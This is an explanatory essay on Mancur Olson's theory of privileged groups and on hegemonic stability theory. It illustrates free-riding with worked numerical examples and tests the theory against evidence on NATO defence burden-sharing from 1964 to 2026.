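# Privileged groups and hegemonic leadership in supplying collective goods

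## What are collective goods, and why does it matter whether one member is dominant?

A collective good, which economists more often call a public good, benefits every member of a group, whether or not that member helped pay for it. Examples include street lighting and a stable world economy. Groups tend to supply too little of such goods because each member does best by letting the others pay. The American economist Mancur Olson described an exception in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If one member gains enough from the good to justify paying for all of it, that member has reason to buy it, and the others benefit too. Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged group". In the 1970s, scholars of international relations began to argue along similar lines that an open and stable world economy needs one dominant state, a view now called hegemonic stability theory.

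### What makes a good collective

Most economists require a public good to have two properties: the supplier cannot exclude people who have not paid, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A loaf of bread has neither property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob, who pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Sally also uses up none of the light when she walks home under it.

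Among states, the usual example of a collective good is a stable world economy. In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner (1989) argue that every country benefits from this stability whether or not it contributed. A small country also knows that its own contribution will hardly affect the outcome, so it has good reason to pursue its private interests and hope that someone else will keep the system going. Enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it is called free-riding.

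Olson's definition was looser than the textbook one. He required only that, once one member of a group has the good, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the other members. "Feasibly" covers cases where exclusion is possible but too expensive to be worthwhile. The same good can be collective for one group and private for another. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. A collective good for one group can also harm people outside it, so supplying one does not necessarily benefit the world as a whole. A tariff helps every firm in the industry that lobbied for it but costs that industry's customers money, and one country's military spending can make its neighbours less safe.

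Some goods have only the second property. Many people can share them at no loss to each other, but the supplier can turn non-payers away. Economists call these club goods, and the standard example is a film in a half-empty cinema. New technology can turn a public good into a club good. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital technology has made it practical to shut listeners out. Sometimes the supplier decides whether to exclude people. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free online economics textbook, uses the textbook itself as an example, since its publishers could charge for access but choose not to. A supplier with that choice has the power to set conditions for entry, which Bob lacks.

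Members of a group also cannot each choose how much of a collective good they get. Citizens disagree about how much national defence they want, but they all live with the amount the country has. If one member of a group pays for the good alone, that member decides how much everyone gets.

### Why a shared interest is not enough

Before Olson, many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as a single person acts on a personal one. Olson objected that people acting on their personal interests does not imply that they will act on shared ones. He wrote that in a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward.

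The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses cleaner air to show why a group may fail to supply a good that all its members want. To use some invented figures, suppose that a thousand households share the air of one valley, and that each can spend $100 on a cleaner car. Each cleaner car brings the valley $1,000 worth of better air, or $1 per household. If every household buys one, each spends $100 and gains $1,000. But a household gets back only $1 from its own $100, so it is $99 better off keeping its old car, whatever the other 999 do. All of them want the clean air, but none has a reason to pay for it. Inferring from the group's gain that each member would gain by contributing is a fallacy of composition.

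The problem was familiar long before Olson analysed it in 1965. David Hume observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that the project will fail if he backs out. Hume thought a thousand people could not manage it, since each would look for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. Olson added a general analysis and a hard test of the view that loyalty or shared ideals will lead people to contribute. Modern states can call on patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet no major state has been able to live on voluntary contributions, and all of them tax.

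Laboratory evidence suggests that Olson's premise is too extreme for individuals, though not by enough to vindicate the older view. In a typical experiment, ten students each receive €10 and privately choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If all ten put in everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who keeps the €10 while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Purely self-interested students would therefore contribute nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions usually come to between 40 and 60 per cent of what would be best for the group, and they fall as the players repeat the game. It is uncertain how far these results apply to governments. Governments also lack the remedy they use at home, taxation, because no higher authority can tax them all.

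### When one member gains more than the whole cost

Even a group of two can fail to supply a good that both members want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a good costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Here, the good is the streetlight. The middle column below shows what each neighbour gains or loses, after paying, in each of the four possible outcomes. In the right-hand column, the streetlight still costs 150 and is still worth 200 in total, but Bob now runs a restaurant on the street, so it is worth 160 to him and 40 to Sally.

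| Who pays | Equal benefits (Bob 100, Sally 100) | Unequal benefits (Bob 160, Sally 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Both, 75 each | Bob 25, Sally 25 | Bob 85, Sally −35 |
| Bob alone | Bob −50, Sally 100 | Bob 10, Sally 40 |
| Sally alone | Bob 100, Sally −50 | Bob 160, Sally −110 |
| Neither | Bob 0, Sally 0 | Bob 0, Sally 0 |

With equal benefits, Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gets 100 instead of 25, and if she does not, he gets 0 instead of −50. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the street stays dark, although each would have been 25 better off sharing the bill. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

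With unequal benefits, Sally still does better by not paying. Bob would like her to buy the lamp, but he knows she won't, so he can either buy it himself and gain 10 or gain nothing. He buys it. Dividing the benefit more unequally was enough to get the lamp bought, even though the group is no richer than before and its members are no more public-spirited.

Whether Bob buys the lamp alone depends on how his benefit compares with its cost, not on how much bigger he is than Sally. If the lamp were worth 140 to him and 20 to her, his stake would be seven times hers and the two would still gain from it jointly, but he would not buy it alone because it would cost more than it was worth to him. Dominance in the ordinary sense of being much larger than everyone else therefore makes a member more likely to pay but does not guarantee it.

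The outcome is also lopsided. Bob pays the entire cost and receives four-fifths of the benefit, but he comes out only 10 ahead, while Sally comes out 40 ahead. If they split the cost in proportion to their benefits, he would pay 120 and she would pay 30, leaving him 40 ahead and her 10. Real neighbours might well negotiate something like this, as Hume's did over the meadow, but in the table each decides alone and only once. Even if they did negotiate, Sally would have a strong bargaining position if she were sure that Bob would buy the lamp anyway.

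### Hegemons, and two meanings of "exploitation"

In the study of international relations, the counterpart of Bob is the hegemon, a state with far more economic or military power than any other. The word implies neither praise nor blame. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* notes that its Greek root means "to lead". The usual example is the United States after the Second World War, which had about a third of the world's output in 1950. The match with Bob is imperfect, because Olson's argument depends on how much a member gains from the good, whereas a hegemon is defined by its power. The two often go together, since the largest economy usually has a great deal to gain from a stable world economy, but a hegemon's power also gives it options that Bob does not have in the table.

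Olson published his theory of groups in 1965. In 1973 the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression had been so deep and long because no country took responsibility for stabilising the world economy. The political scientist Robert Gilpin developed a related argument in 1975, and Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) applied a similar argument to the openness of trade. Both put more weight than Kindleberger had on the dominant state's own interests. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008), a chapter on the history of the field, traces the name "hegemonic stability" to a paper that Robert Keohane published in 1980. But Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can cooperate without a hegemon. Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) then separated the theory into a "benevolent" and a "coercive" strand,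 and pointed out that both have to assume that the international issues in question are public goods.

Olson wrote of a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, meaning that the largest member bears a greater share of the cost than its share of the benefit. He regretted the term's moral overtones but kept it because it was in common use. In discussions of hegemony, "exploitation" usually means the opposite, that a dominant state uses its position to take advantage of weaker ones. "Disproportionate burden" is a clearer name for Olson's pattern, and it reserves "exploit" for what a leader may do to others.

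The streetlight shows how close the two can be. After buying the lamp, Bob might also be strong enough to make Sally pay, just as states, in Cohen's example, can threaten to cut off trade or investment to make others share the cost of public goods. If Bob charges her 30, he ends her free-riding and she is still 10 better off than she was without the lamp. If he charges her 60, the lamp's cost and benefits are the same, but she is 20 worse off than if nobody had put it up, and his gain is 70 instead of the 10 he gets when she pays nothing.

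When a leader is able to supply a collective good, the practical questions are whether it will, how much it will supply, and who will pay. On Kindleberger's account, the United States was able to steady the world economy between the wars but was unwilling to. Even a willing leader may supply too little. Suppose a second lamp would cost 60 and be worth a further 50 to Bob and 20 to Sally. The neighbours would gain from it together, but Bob would stop at one lamp because he counts only his own benefit. A leader with no power over the others has to pay most of the cost, while a leader with a great deal of power can decide for itself whether the charge is 30 or 60.

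## When will one member pay for a good that everyone enjoys?

Bob could buy one streetlight or two, but most collective goods can be supplied in finer amounts. A navy can patrol more or less of the sea, and a central bank can lend more or less in a panic. Olson's model therefore lets a member choose whether to buy a good and how much of it to buy. The model's four quantities are T, the level of the good; C, the total cost of that level; V, the value of that level to the whole group; and F, the fraction of that value that goes to a particular member.

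Olson gave the example of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. T is the rebate per dollar of property, C is the cost of the lobbying, V is the total tax the owners save, and F is one owner's share of the property, which is larger for someone with vast estates than for someone with a cottage. An owner who pays for the whole campaign gains FV and spends C.

### How much to buy, and whether to buy any

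A member keeps buying as long as the next unit is worth more to it than the unit costs. Because it receives only the fraction F of each unit's value, it stops at the level where

F × dV/dT = dC/dT.

dV/dT is the value that one more unit adds for the whole group, and dC/dT is what that unit adds to the cost. The group does best where dV/dT equals dC/dT, with no F in the equation. Since F is less than one, a lone buyer normally buys too little, as Bob did when he stopped at one lamp.

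This rule gives the amount a member would buy if it bought any. The member may still do better to buy nothing, because the first units of a collective good tend to be expensive. Owners may have to set up an organisation before they can lobby, and a half-built bridge is useless. A member gains from paying alone only if its total benefit, FV, exceeds the total cost, C, at the chosen amount, or equivalently if F > C/V. Olson thought this test mattered more than the amount, since if no member passes it, the group may get nothing.

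An invented example shows how the two rules work together. Let V = 120√T and C = 20 + 10T. The square root makes each further unit worth less than the one before, and the 20 is a start-up cost that a buyer pays only if it buys something. One more unit adds 60/√T to the group's value and 10 to the cost, so a lone buyer stops where 60F/√T = 10, which gives T = 36F². At that level the good is worth 720F² to the buyer and costs 20 + 360F², so the buyer gains only if F exceeds about 0.236.

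| Member's fraction F | Units it would buy alone | Cost | Benefit to the buyer | Buyer's net gain | Free benefit to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23 | 250 | 461 | 210 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 110 | 180 | 70 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 52 | 65 | 12 | 151 |
| 0.2 | None (its best purchase, 1.4 units, would lose it 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group as a whole would do best with 36 units, which are worth 720 and cost 380. A member that gets half the value supplies only 9 units, a quarter of that amount, because each additional unit would cost it more than it gains. It would still gain overall from paying for 31 units. Even a member that gets four-fifths of the value stops at 23.

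Five equal members, each with an F of 0.2, supply nothing, although 36 units would leave them better off by 340 in total. If the total value stays the same but one member receives half of it and the other four receive an eighth each, the group gets 9 units. Olson concluded that unequal groups are more likely than equal ones to obtain some of a good, and that they come closer to the best amount. The shape of the value curve also matters. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, found that diminishing returns, as in this example, make it most likely that a few members will supply a good for others who do nothing.

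### What the model leaves out

The members could do better by striking a bargain. According to Olson, a voluntary group reaches the best level only if its members share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to the benefit they get from it. If the member with half the value pays for the first 9 units, and the others agree to pay half the cost of every unit after that, the large member has reason to continue to 36 units. Its net gain rises from 70 to 115, and the others' combined net gain rises from 180 to 225.

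Splitting the whole bill in half would also produce 36 units and sounds fairer, but it would leave the others only 170 ahead, less than they get from 9 free units. Like Sally, they can refuse if they are sure of getting the free units anyway.

Olson's algebra leaves out such bargains because it assumes that each member acts independently. He argued in a footnote that bargaining would usually lead to much the same result. A large member can threaten to buy less, but he thought the threat would not be credible because the large member would suffer more from the cut than a small one. In the example, the small member suffers more. If the large member cuts its purchase from 9 units to 4, it loses 60 in benefits but saves 50 in costs, so it is only 10 worse off, while a member with an F of 0.3 loses 36 and saves nothing. The threat is still weak, because the large member would rather buy 9 units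 than carry it out. If it expected to face the same partners again, however, it might accept the loss of 10 in order to be believed next time.

The model also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to every member, however much they have already spent. Olson acknowledged that this exaggerates how much of the cost falls on the largest member. A member that has spent heavily on the good will value its remaining money more, while members who got it for free are better off and may want to buy a little more of it. The extent of any disproportionate burden on large members is an empirical question.

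### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by comparing F with C/V. In a privileged group, F exceeds C/V for at least one member, so the group may get the good without any organisation or agreement. Bob and Sally's street becomes a privileged group once Bob has a restaurant there.

In an intermediate group, no member would gain from paying alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether others are contributing. The five equal members are probably such a group. If they have agreed to share the cost and one stops paying, the bill for each of the others rises by a quarter, and they may stop paying too. Members can foresee this, so each may decide to keep paying. Olson thought that theory could not predict whether such a group would obtain the good, but that it would need some coordination to do so. Two of the five acting together would have a combined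 fraction of 0.4, enough to make a purchase worthwhile, but they would have to agree on it first.

A latent group is so large that no one notices what any one member does. In a valley where a thousand households share the same air, nobody would react if one household kept its old car. Such a group needs compulsion or separate rewards to supply the good. Olson called these selective incentives because they depend on whether a particular member has contributed.

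The boundary between intermediate and latent groups depends on information as well as group size. Olson defined "noticeable" by what members know, so an organisation that publishes everyone's contributions can reveal free-riding that was previously hidden. He doubted that groups could do much more than this to make members' contributions noticeable.

### Why even a privileged group may go without

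Olson wrote of a "presumption" that a privileged group will obtain its good. He chose a cautious word because several members might each be willing to pay for the good alone, and each might hold back, believing another would pay. He thought it unlikely that they would all make this mistake permanently.

However, a member can have good reason to hold back. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes two fishermen who each earn 10 units but are threatened by foreign trawlers. Lobbying the government for protection would cost 4. If neither lobbies, each man's income falls to 2. If one pays for the lobbying alone, he keeps 6 and the other keeps 10. Each would rather pay alone than have nobody lobby, but would much prefer that the other pay.

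Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best choice depends on what the other does. If the fishermen cannot communicate and each chooses at random in the way game theory recommends, both refuse one time in nine. They could avoid that by tossing a coin to decide who pays.

The member with the most to gain may not be the one who pays. Suppose three members have fractions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and anyone who buys must meet the start-up cost of 20. The member with 0.3 would buy 3.2 units if it had to. The largest member would then gain 108 for free, compared with 70 if it bought 9 units itself. It would not add to the supply, because going from 3.2 units to 9 would cost it 78 and bring it only 72. The largest member can therefore push the cost onto the second largest if it can convincingly commit to buying nothing, and the group then gets about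 a third as much of the good. FAO reaches the same conclusion about a rich and a poor user of a shared resource, finding that the poor user pays if the rich one can move first and make its refusal clear.

The presumption that the good will be supplied is strongest when only one member would pay for it alone. In the group where one member gets half the benefit and four get an eighth each, the large member has no one else to wait for. A second large member could give the group another possible supplier, but each would then have a reason to wait for the other to pay.

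In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2008) ran a laboratory experiment in Amsterdam on groups in which one member gains from supplying the good alone. Three players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common pot. In normal groups, every token in the pot paid each player half a token. In privileged groups, it paid one player one and a half tokens instead, so that player maximized their own earnings by contributing everything, whatever the others did. The privileged groups contributed more than the normal ones but still well below the maximum.

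In other sessions, players could see what the others had contributed and pay one token to take three from someone else. This kind of punishment usually raises contributions a great deal. It raised them much less in privileged groups, which contributed no more than normal groups that could also punish. The favoured players did not consistently punish the worst free-riders, and the players they punished responded only weakly.

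The payoffs may explain why the free-riders resisted pressure. If the favoured player alone contributes all 20 tokens, everyone earns 30. If all three contribute everything, the favoured player earns 90 and the other two still earn 30 each. The group's total rises from 90 to 150, but the whole increase goes to the player who was already willing to contribute. The others might have been easier to persuade if the gains had been divided differently. The groups were also very small and the stakes low, so the experiment is better evidence of why free-riders resist pressure than of how governments would behave.

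### When members want each other gone

So far, nobody in the group has had a reason to mind the others' presence. Olson contrasted such groups with firms in a market, for which a high price is a collective good. A firm that restricts its output also raises the price for its competitors, so the question is when one firm would restrict output alone.

His answer has the same form as before. Suppose that production costs nothing and that a 1 per cent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4 per cent. A firm with a quarter of the market must cut its own sales by 4 per cent to get that rise, so it roughly breaks even. A firm with half the market needs to cut its sales by only 2 per cent, so it has reason to do so, and its competitors get the higher price without cutting their own output. Among a thousand equal firms, none would cut output unless the price responded 250 times as strongly.

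But customers will buy only so much at the high price, and every sale one firm makes is lost to the others, so each firm would like its rivals to leave the industry. Olson called this kind of good an exclusive collective good. While the rivals remain, however, an agreement to restrict output needs almost all of them, because a single firm that stays out can expand and take the sales the others have given up. Any firm can therefore threaten to stay out unless it gets a large share of the profits. As a result, such groups bargain a great deal, and their agreements are fragile.

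A group that lobbies for lower taxes welcomes anyone who will join, because a new member takes little or nothing away from the old ones and may help pay for the lobbying. The group can also usually succeed even if a few people refuse to join. Olson called this kind of goal an inclusive collective good.

Whether members cooperate or try to exclude each other depends on the good they want, and the same members can do both. Firms that would happily see each other go bankrupt will join forces to ask for a tariff. Trade unions call for the solidarity of all workers, but also set apprenticeship rules that keep workers out of particular trades. A dominant member may likewise support the others when it wants one good and try to get rid of them when it wants another.

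### Do larger groups really do worse?

Olson concluded from his model that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." As a group grows, each member's fraction of the benefit shrinks, it becomes less likely that one member or a handful will gain enough to pay for the good, and it costs more to organise everyone. In *Group size paradox*, Pecorino (2025) describes Olson's political lesson that concentrated interests tend to defeat diffuse ones. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had already imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one man, who will work hard for it while the others hardly resist.

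The sociologists Oliver and Marwell objected in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that the argument holds only if the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. Their example is a university department whose members must share all their computer terminals. If half the staff want to work at any one time, a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. In the small department, a $500 terminal improves its buyer's own access by a tenth, so the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000. In the large one, it improves the buyer's access by a hundredth, and the buyer would have to value full access at more than $50,000.

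Many collective goods have a fixed cost. A bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. A member deciding whether to pay for such a good has no reason to care how many others will benefit.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, newcomers join and double the value of the good to the group, so that V = 240√T, while the cost stays the same. The largest member's fraction, F, falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but its benefit from any given amount of the good is unchanged. It still buys 9 units, paying 110 for a benefit of 180. The threshold for F also falls, from 0.236 to about 0.118. If the newcomers had doubled the cost as well, the largest member would have bought only 2.25 units, for a net gain of 5. If they had tripled the cost, it would have bought nothing.

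Larger groups may even be more likely to have a willing payer. Oliver and Marwell imagined computer centres that can join an international network if one user pays the whole fee, where one user in a hundred is both keen enough and rich enough to do so. The chance that a centre with n users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 10 users, about 63 per cent for 100, and nearly 100 per cent for 1,000. By the same reasoning, a large and unequal group may need fewer contributors than a small one. In another of their examples, users contribute to a $125 program and are willing to give $5 on average, with a few willing to give much more. The smallest number who could cover the cost is 15 in a group of 100 and 7 in a group of 10,000.

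Olson acknowledged this possibility in a footnote. He conceded that a large group could get a little of a good if the good was very cheap and its cost did not rise as millions of people joined, but he dismissed the case as "empirically trivial". He also pointed out, correctly, that the supply would be far too small. In the enlarged group, the ideal amount rises from 36 units to 144 while the largest member still buys 9, so the share it supplies falls from a quarter to a sixteenth.

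The dispute is largely about how often costs stay fixed. Oliver and Marwell thought that they often do, especially when the aim is to change government policy. They cited a study of the American riots of the 1960s, which found that the best predictor of disorder was the size of a city's black population. This fits their view, though joining a riot is rather different from paying for a public good. On the cost of organising, they replied that only contributors need to find each other, and that rich people tend to know other rich people.

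In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray showed that a large group can have an advantage even when its members must divide the prize. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. If a group doubles in size, each member's share of the prize halves and each member works less hard. But if doubling a person's effort more than doubles the burden of the next unit, as happens when people give up their time, halving the reward cuts each person's effort by less than half, so the group's total effort rises. Although the larger group wins more often, each member can expect less than in a smaller one when they divide the whole prize.

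Experiments also suggest that large groups can provide public goods. In laboratory games run by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018), groups of up to 100 people did so as well as small groups, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference.

These objections do not refute the claim about privileged groups. Esteban and Ray deliberately left out members who would pay alone, so their results do not test it, and Oliver and Marwell relied on such members in their network example. Their objection does show that a privileged group need not be small. A member will pay for a good if its own gain exceeds the cost, and the number of others who benefit matters only if they add to that cost. A dominant state's reason to keep the sea lanes open does not weaken when more countries start to trade, unless it also has to patrol more sea.

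## Do small members really free-ride on the largest one?

Olson's model implies that the largest member of a group will pay more than its share, but does not specify how much more. Military alliances have given economists their best test of this prediction, because governments publish their defence spending and a country that deters a common enemy also protects its allies.

In the early 1960s, many observers thought that the United States was bearing too much of the cost of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which it had founded in 1949 with Canada and ten European countries. The smaller European members spent a lower percentage of their income on defence than the United States did, though they seemed to have more reason to spend heavily, since they were nearer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves alone. Some attributed the difference to American moral superiority,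 but Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, looked for an explanation in national interest.

### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

An ally's defence spending works like extra income for a country, because it frees the country to spend some of its own money on other things. A country's reaction curve shows how much it will spend on defence at each level of spending by its allies. Two allies settle where their curves cross, since neither then wants to change its budget. If one country wants far more defence than the other, the curves may never cross, and the country that wants more supplies all the defence.

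Olson and Zeckhauser illustrated this with two imaginary allies. Big Atlantis has twice the population and income of Little Atlantis, so their people are equally rich, and they have the same tastes. To add invented figures, suppose their incomes are 200 and 100, and each would spend a tenth of its income on defence if it stood alone. Their spending as allies depends on how far each cuts its own budget when the other spends more.

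| Each country's response when its ally spends 1 more | Big Atlantis spends | Little Atlantis spends | Total defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its own spending by 1 | 20 (10% of income) | 0 | 20 |
| Cuts its own spending by 0.25 | 18.7 (9.3%) | 5.3 (5.3%) | 24 |
| Cuts nothing | 20 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 30 |

A country that cuts its defence budget by the full amount an ally adds wants a fixed quantity of defence and does not mind who supplies it. Suppose Little Atlantis wants 10 units of defence and Big Atlantis wants 20. Once Big Atlantis buys its 20, Little Atlantis has more than it would have bought itself, so it pays nothing.

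Real countries are unlikely to respond so sharply, because free protection leaves the small ally better off and paying for it leaves the large one with less to spend. Olson and Zeckhauser thought these income effects were probably very important, partly because governments find it hard to raise taxes far above customary levels. In the middle case, Little Atlantis does contribute, but Big Atlantis still pays 78 per cent of the bill with 67 per cent of their combined income. A proportional split would not last. If Big Atlantis spent twice as much as Little Atlantis, another unit of defence would still be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis as to its ally but would cost both the same, so Big Atlantis would want to buy more or Little Atlantis would want to buy less.

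The exception is a country that puts all of any extra income into defence. Its ally's spending makes it richer, but it spends the whole gain on defence, so it doesn't cut its own defence spending. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this might happen in all-out war or at times of extreme insecurity. Between 1941 and 1944, American mobilisation made the Allied side stronger and stronger, yet Britain kept up its own war effort. Even then, the allies would buy too little defence, because each would still consider only its own benefit.

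### The 1964 figures

If larger countries value defence more, they should spend a higher percentage of their income on it. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this with 1964 figures for 14 NATO members, leaving out Iceland. The United States, the largest, spent 9.0 per cent of its gross national product on defence. Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7 per cent. The correlation between the countries' rankings by national product and by percentage spent on defence was 0.490, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If the two were unrelated, a positive correlation that high would occur less than one time in twenty. Figures for 1960 gave 0.635, and differences in income per head did not explain the pattern.

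The fit was loose, however. Portugal had the second smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7 per cent of its product on defence, more than any member except the United States, because it was fighting to keep its colony of Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO's purposes. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. But the result also depends heavily on the largest and smallest members. With Portugal included but the United States and Luxembourg left out, the correlation among the remaining 12 is only about 0.19. The largest member clearly paid the most and the smallest the least, but size was a poor predictor of what the countries in between would pay.

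Olson and Zeckhauser had stronger evidence from NATO's common pipelines and supply depots, whose cost the allies split by negotiated percentages. Each country therefore paid only part of the price of any addition, an arrangement that Olson had said would lead a group to supply the best amount. Here the pattern reversed, and larger countries tended to pay a smaller percentage of their income (a correlation of −0.538). Relative to its income, Norway contributed about seven times as much as the United States.

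The comparison is imperfect because the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host countries. Still, the same governments shared two costs in opposite ways, which is hard to explain by differences in national character. A similar contrast exists today. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit* (2026), a briefing from a Washington research institute, the United States pays about 15 per cent of NATO's common funds under an agreed formula, but accounts for more than half of the allies' total military spending, for which each government sets its own budget.

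Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that appeals to small allies to pay a "fair" share would be divisive and ineffective, because those allies were acting in their own interest. They recommended changing the incentives by having members share the cost of each addition to the alliance's forces, as they already did for pipelines.

### When defence also serves the country that pays

An army can serve its own country without helping its allies, as Portugal's did in Angola, and the country has to pay for those services itself. Olson and Zeckhauser treated such private benefits as a qualification to their model. Later economists built a new model around them, often called the joint-product model because one defence budget yields several products at once.

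*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) explains why allies can share some kinds of defense more easily than others. A nuclear arsenal that deters an attack on 15 countries can deter an attack on 18 at no extra cost, provided the enemy believes the threat. During the Cold War, the large number of American troops and their families in West Germany made the threat believable, because an invasion would have killed many of them. Conventional troops are harder to share. An army on one stretch of border protects the land behind it better than it protects a distant ally, and it is spread thinner if it has to cover a longer front. British forces in the Falkland Islands, 12,000 kilometres away, for example, protected only British interests.

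Suppose Little Atlantis needs 8 units of its own to guard a border that Big Atlantis's army does not cover. It will spend 8 whatever Big Atlantis does. The more of its security a country can get only from its own forces, the less it can save by relying on an ally, and the weaker the link between size and burden should be. Olson and Zeckhauser had already noted that allies who distrust one another have more reason to arm, so a quarrel inside an alliance may increase its total forces, though it also makes them harder to coordinate. Greece and Turkey, NATO members with a long dispute over Cyprus, have both spent heavily for their size.

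A change in NATO's strategy provided a test. Until the mid-1960s, the alliance relied on the threat that the United States would answer a Soviet attack with massive nuclear retaliation. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", under which it would meet an attack with a measured reply and escalate if necessary. Allies now needed conventional forces, and an ally that neglected them might become the weak point an enemy chose to attack. The new model therefore predicted that small members would start to pay more in line with what they gained.

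Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* reviews several earlier studies, which largely agree that larger allies spent a higher percentage of their income on defense until about 1966. After that, the relationship was almost never statistically significant. But with about 15 countries, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.45 to pass the usual significance test, so the studies could have missed a modest tendency for small members to free-ride.

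Sandler and Shimizu then ran the test for each year from 1999 to 2010. Up to 2009, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.19, which is almost no sign of a disproportionate burden on large members. The 2010 correlation was higher, at 0.27, but still not statistically significant. Holding income per head constant raised it to 0.36, which was significant only at a looser threshold that some years in the mid-2000s had also met. The clearest result came from a broader measure that added foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to defence spending, which produced a significant correlation of 0.54 in 2010. Several of NATO's newer and poorer members had cut their defence budgets sharply that year. Latvia's fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP).

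Sandler and Shimizu also compared each country's share of NATO's military spending with its share of the benefits, which they estimated from its economy, population, exposed borders and terrorist attacks. The two shares matched reasonably well until about 2002 and then diverged. The American share of spending rose from 56 per cent in 1999 to 68 per cent in 2010, while its estimated share of the benefits stayed at around a quarter. The benefit estimates are rough. Canada's estimated share was 17 per cent in 1999, apparently because of its very long coastline. Much American spending also served commitments outside NATO, so they advised against reading too much into the gap.

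### Who pays now

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO's leaders agreed that each member should spend 2 per cent of its GDP on defence. At a summit in The Hague in 2025, they replaced this with a target of 5 per cent by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent must go to core military needs, while up to 1.5 per cent can cover related projects such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks (NATO, 2026). Spain negotiated an exemption.

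The table below gives core defence spending as a percentage of GDP. The figures for 2014 and 2021 come from NATO (2025). The estimates for 2026 come from Bayer's *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) and *Defence Spending* (2026), a review by the Estonian research centre ICDS.

| Country | 2014 | 2021 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 1.95 | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 1.90 | 2.02 | 5.11 |
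| Latvia | 0.97 | 2.16 | 4.92 |
| Poland | 1.86 | 2.19 | 4.68 |
| Greece | 2.24 | 3.66 | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.71 | 3.48 | 3.17 |
| Germany | 1.16 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.56 |
| France | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.22 |
| Italy | 1.13 | 1.52 | 2.1 |
| Portugal | 1.31 | 1.52 | 2.1 |
| Belgium | 0.97 | 1.04 | 2.0 |

The three Baltic states are among NATO's smallest economies, and they now spend a much higher percentage of their income on defense than the United States does. Italy, one of the largest members, spends about the same percentage as Portugal. By Olson and Zeckhauser's test, applied to NATO's figures, the correlation between a member's size and the percentage it spends was about 0.29 in 2014 and only about 0.07 in 2024.

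The United States still spends the most in total. ICDS puts its 2026 spending at about $850 billion, against $634 billion for Canada and the European members together. The American share of total spending fell from 70 per cent in 2021 to 57 per cent in 2026, while the American share of the members' combined GDP was about 52 per cent in both years. The gap between the two shares therefore shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 6.

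The United States may not be carrying even the remaining excess for its allies. NATO's definition of defense spending covers what a country spends on its own armed forces wherever they serve, so an American ship in the Pacific counts in full. If a fifth of American spending did nothing for the other allies, and all of theirs served the alliance, the remaining four-fifths would be in line with the country's income. Nobody knows the right fraction, because the same ship or aircraft can serve in the Atlantic or the Pacific.

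### American pressure or the Russian threat?

American officials have asked the Europeans to pay more since at least 1951, when General Eisenhower, then NATO's commander in Europe, warned that the American deployment was not sustainable. For decades the requests achieved little, as Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected. European spending has since risen quickly, but the Russian threat and American pressure have grown over the same period, so it is difficult to separate their effects.

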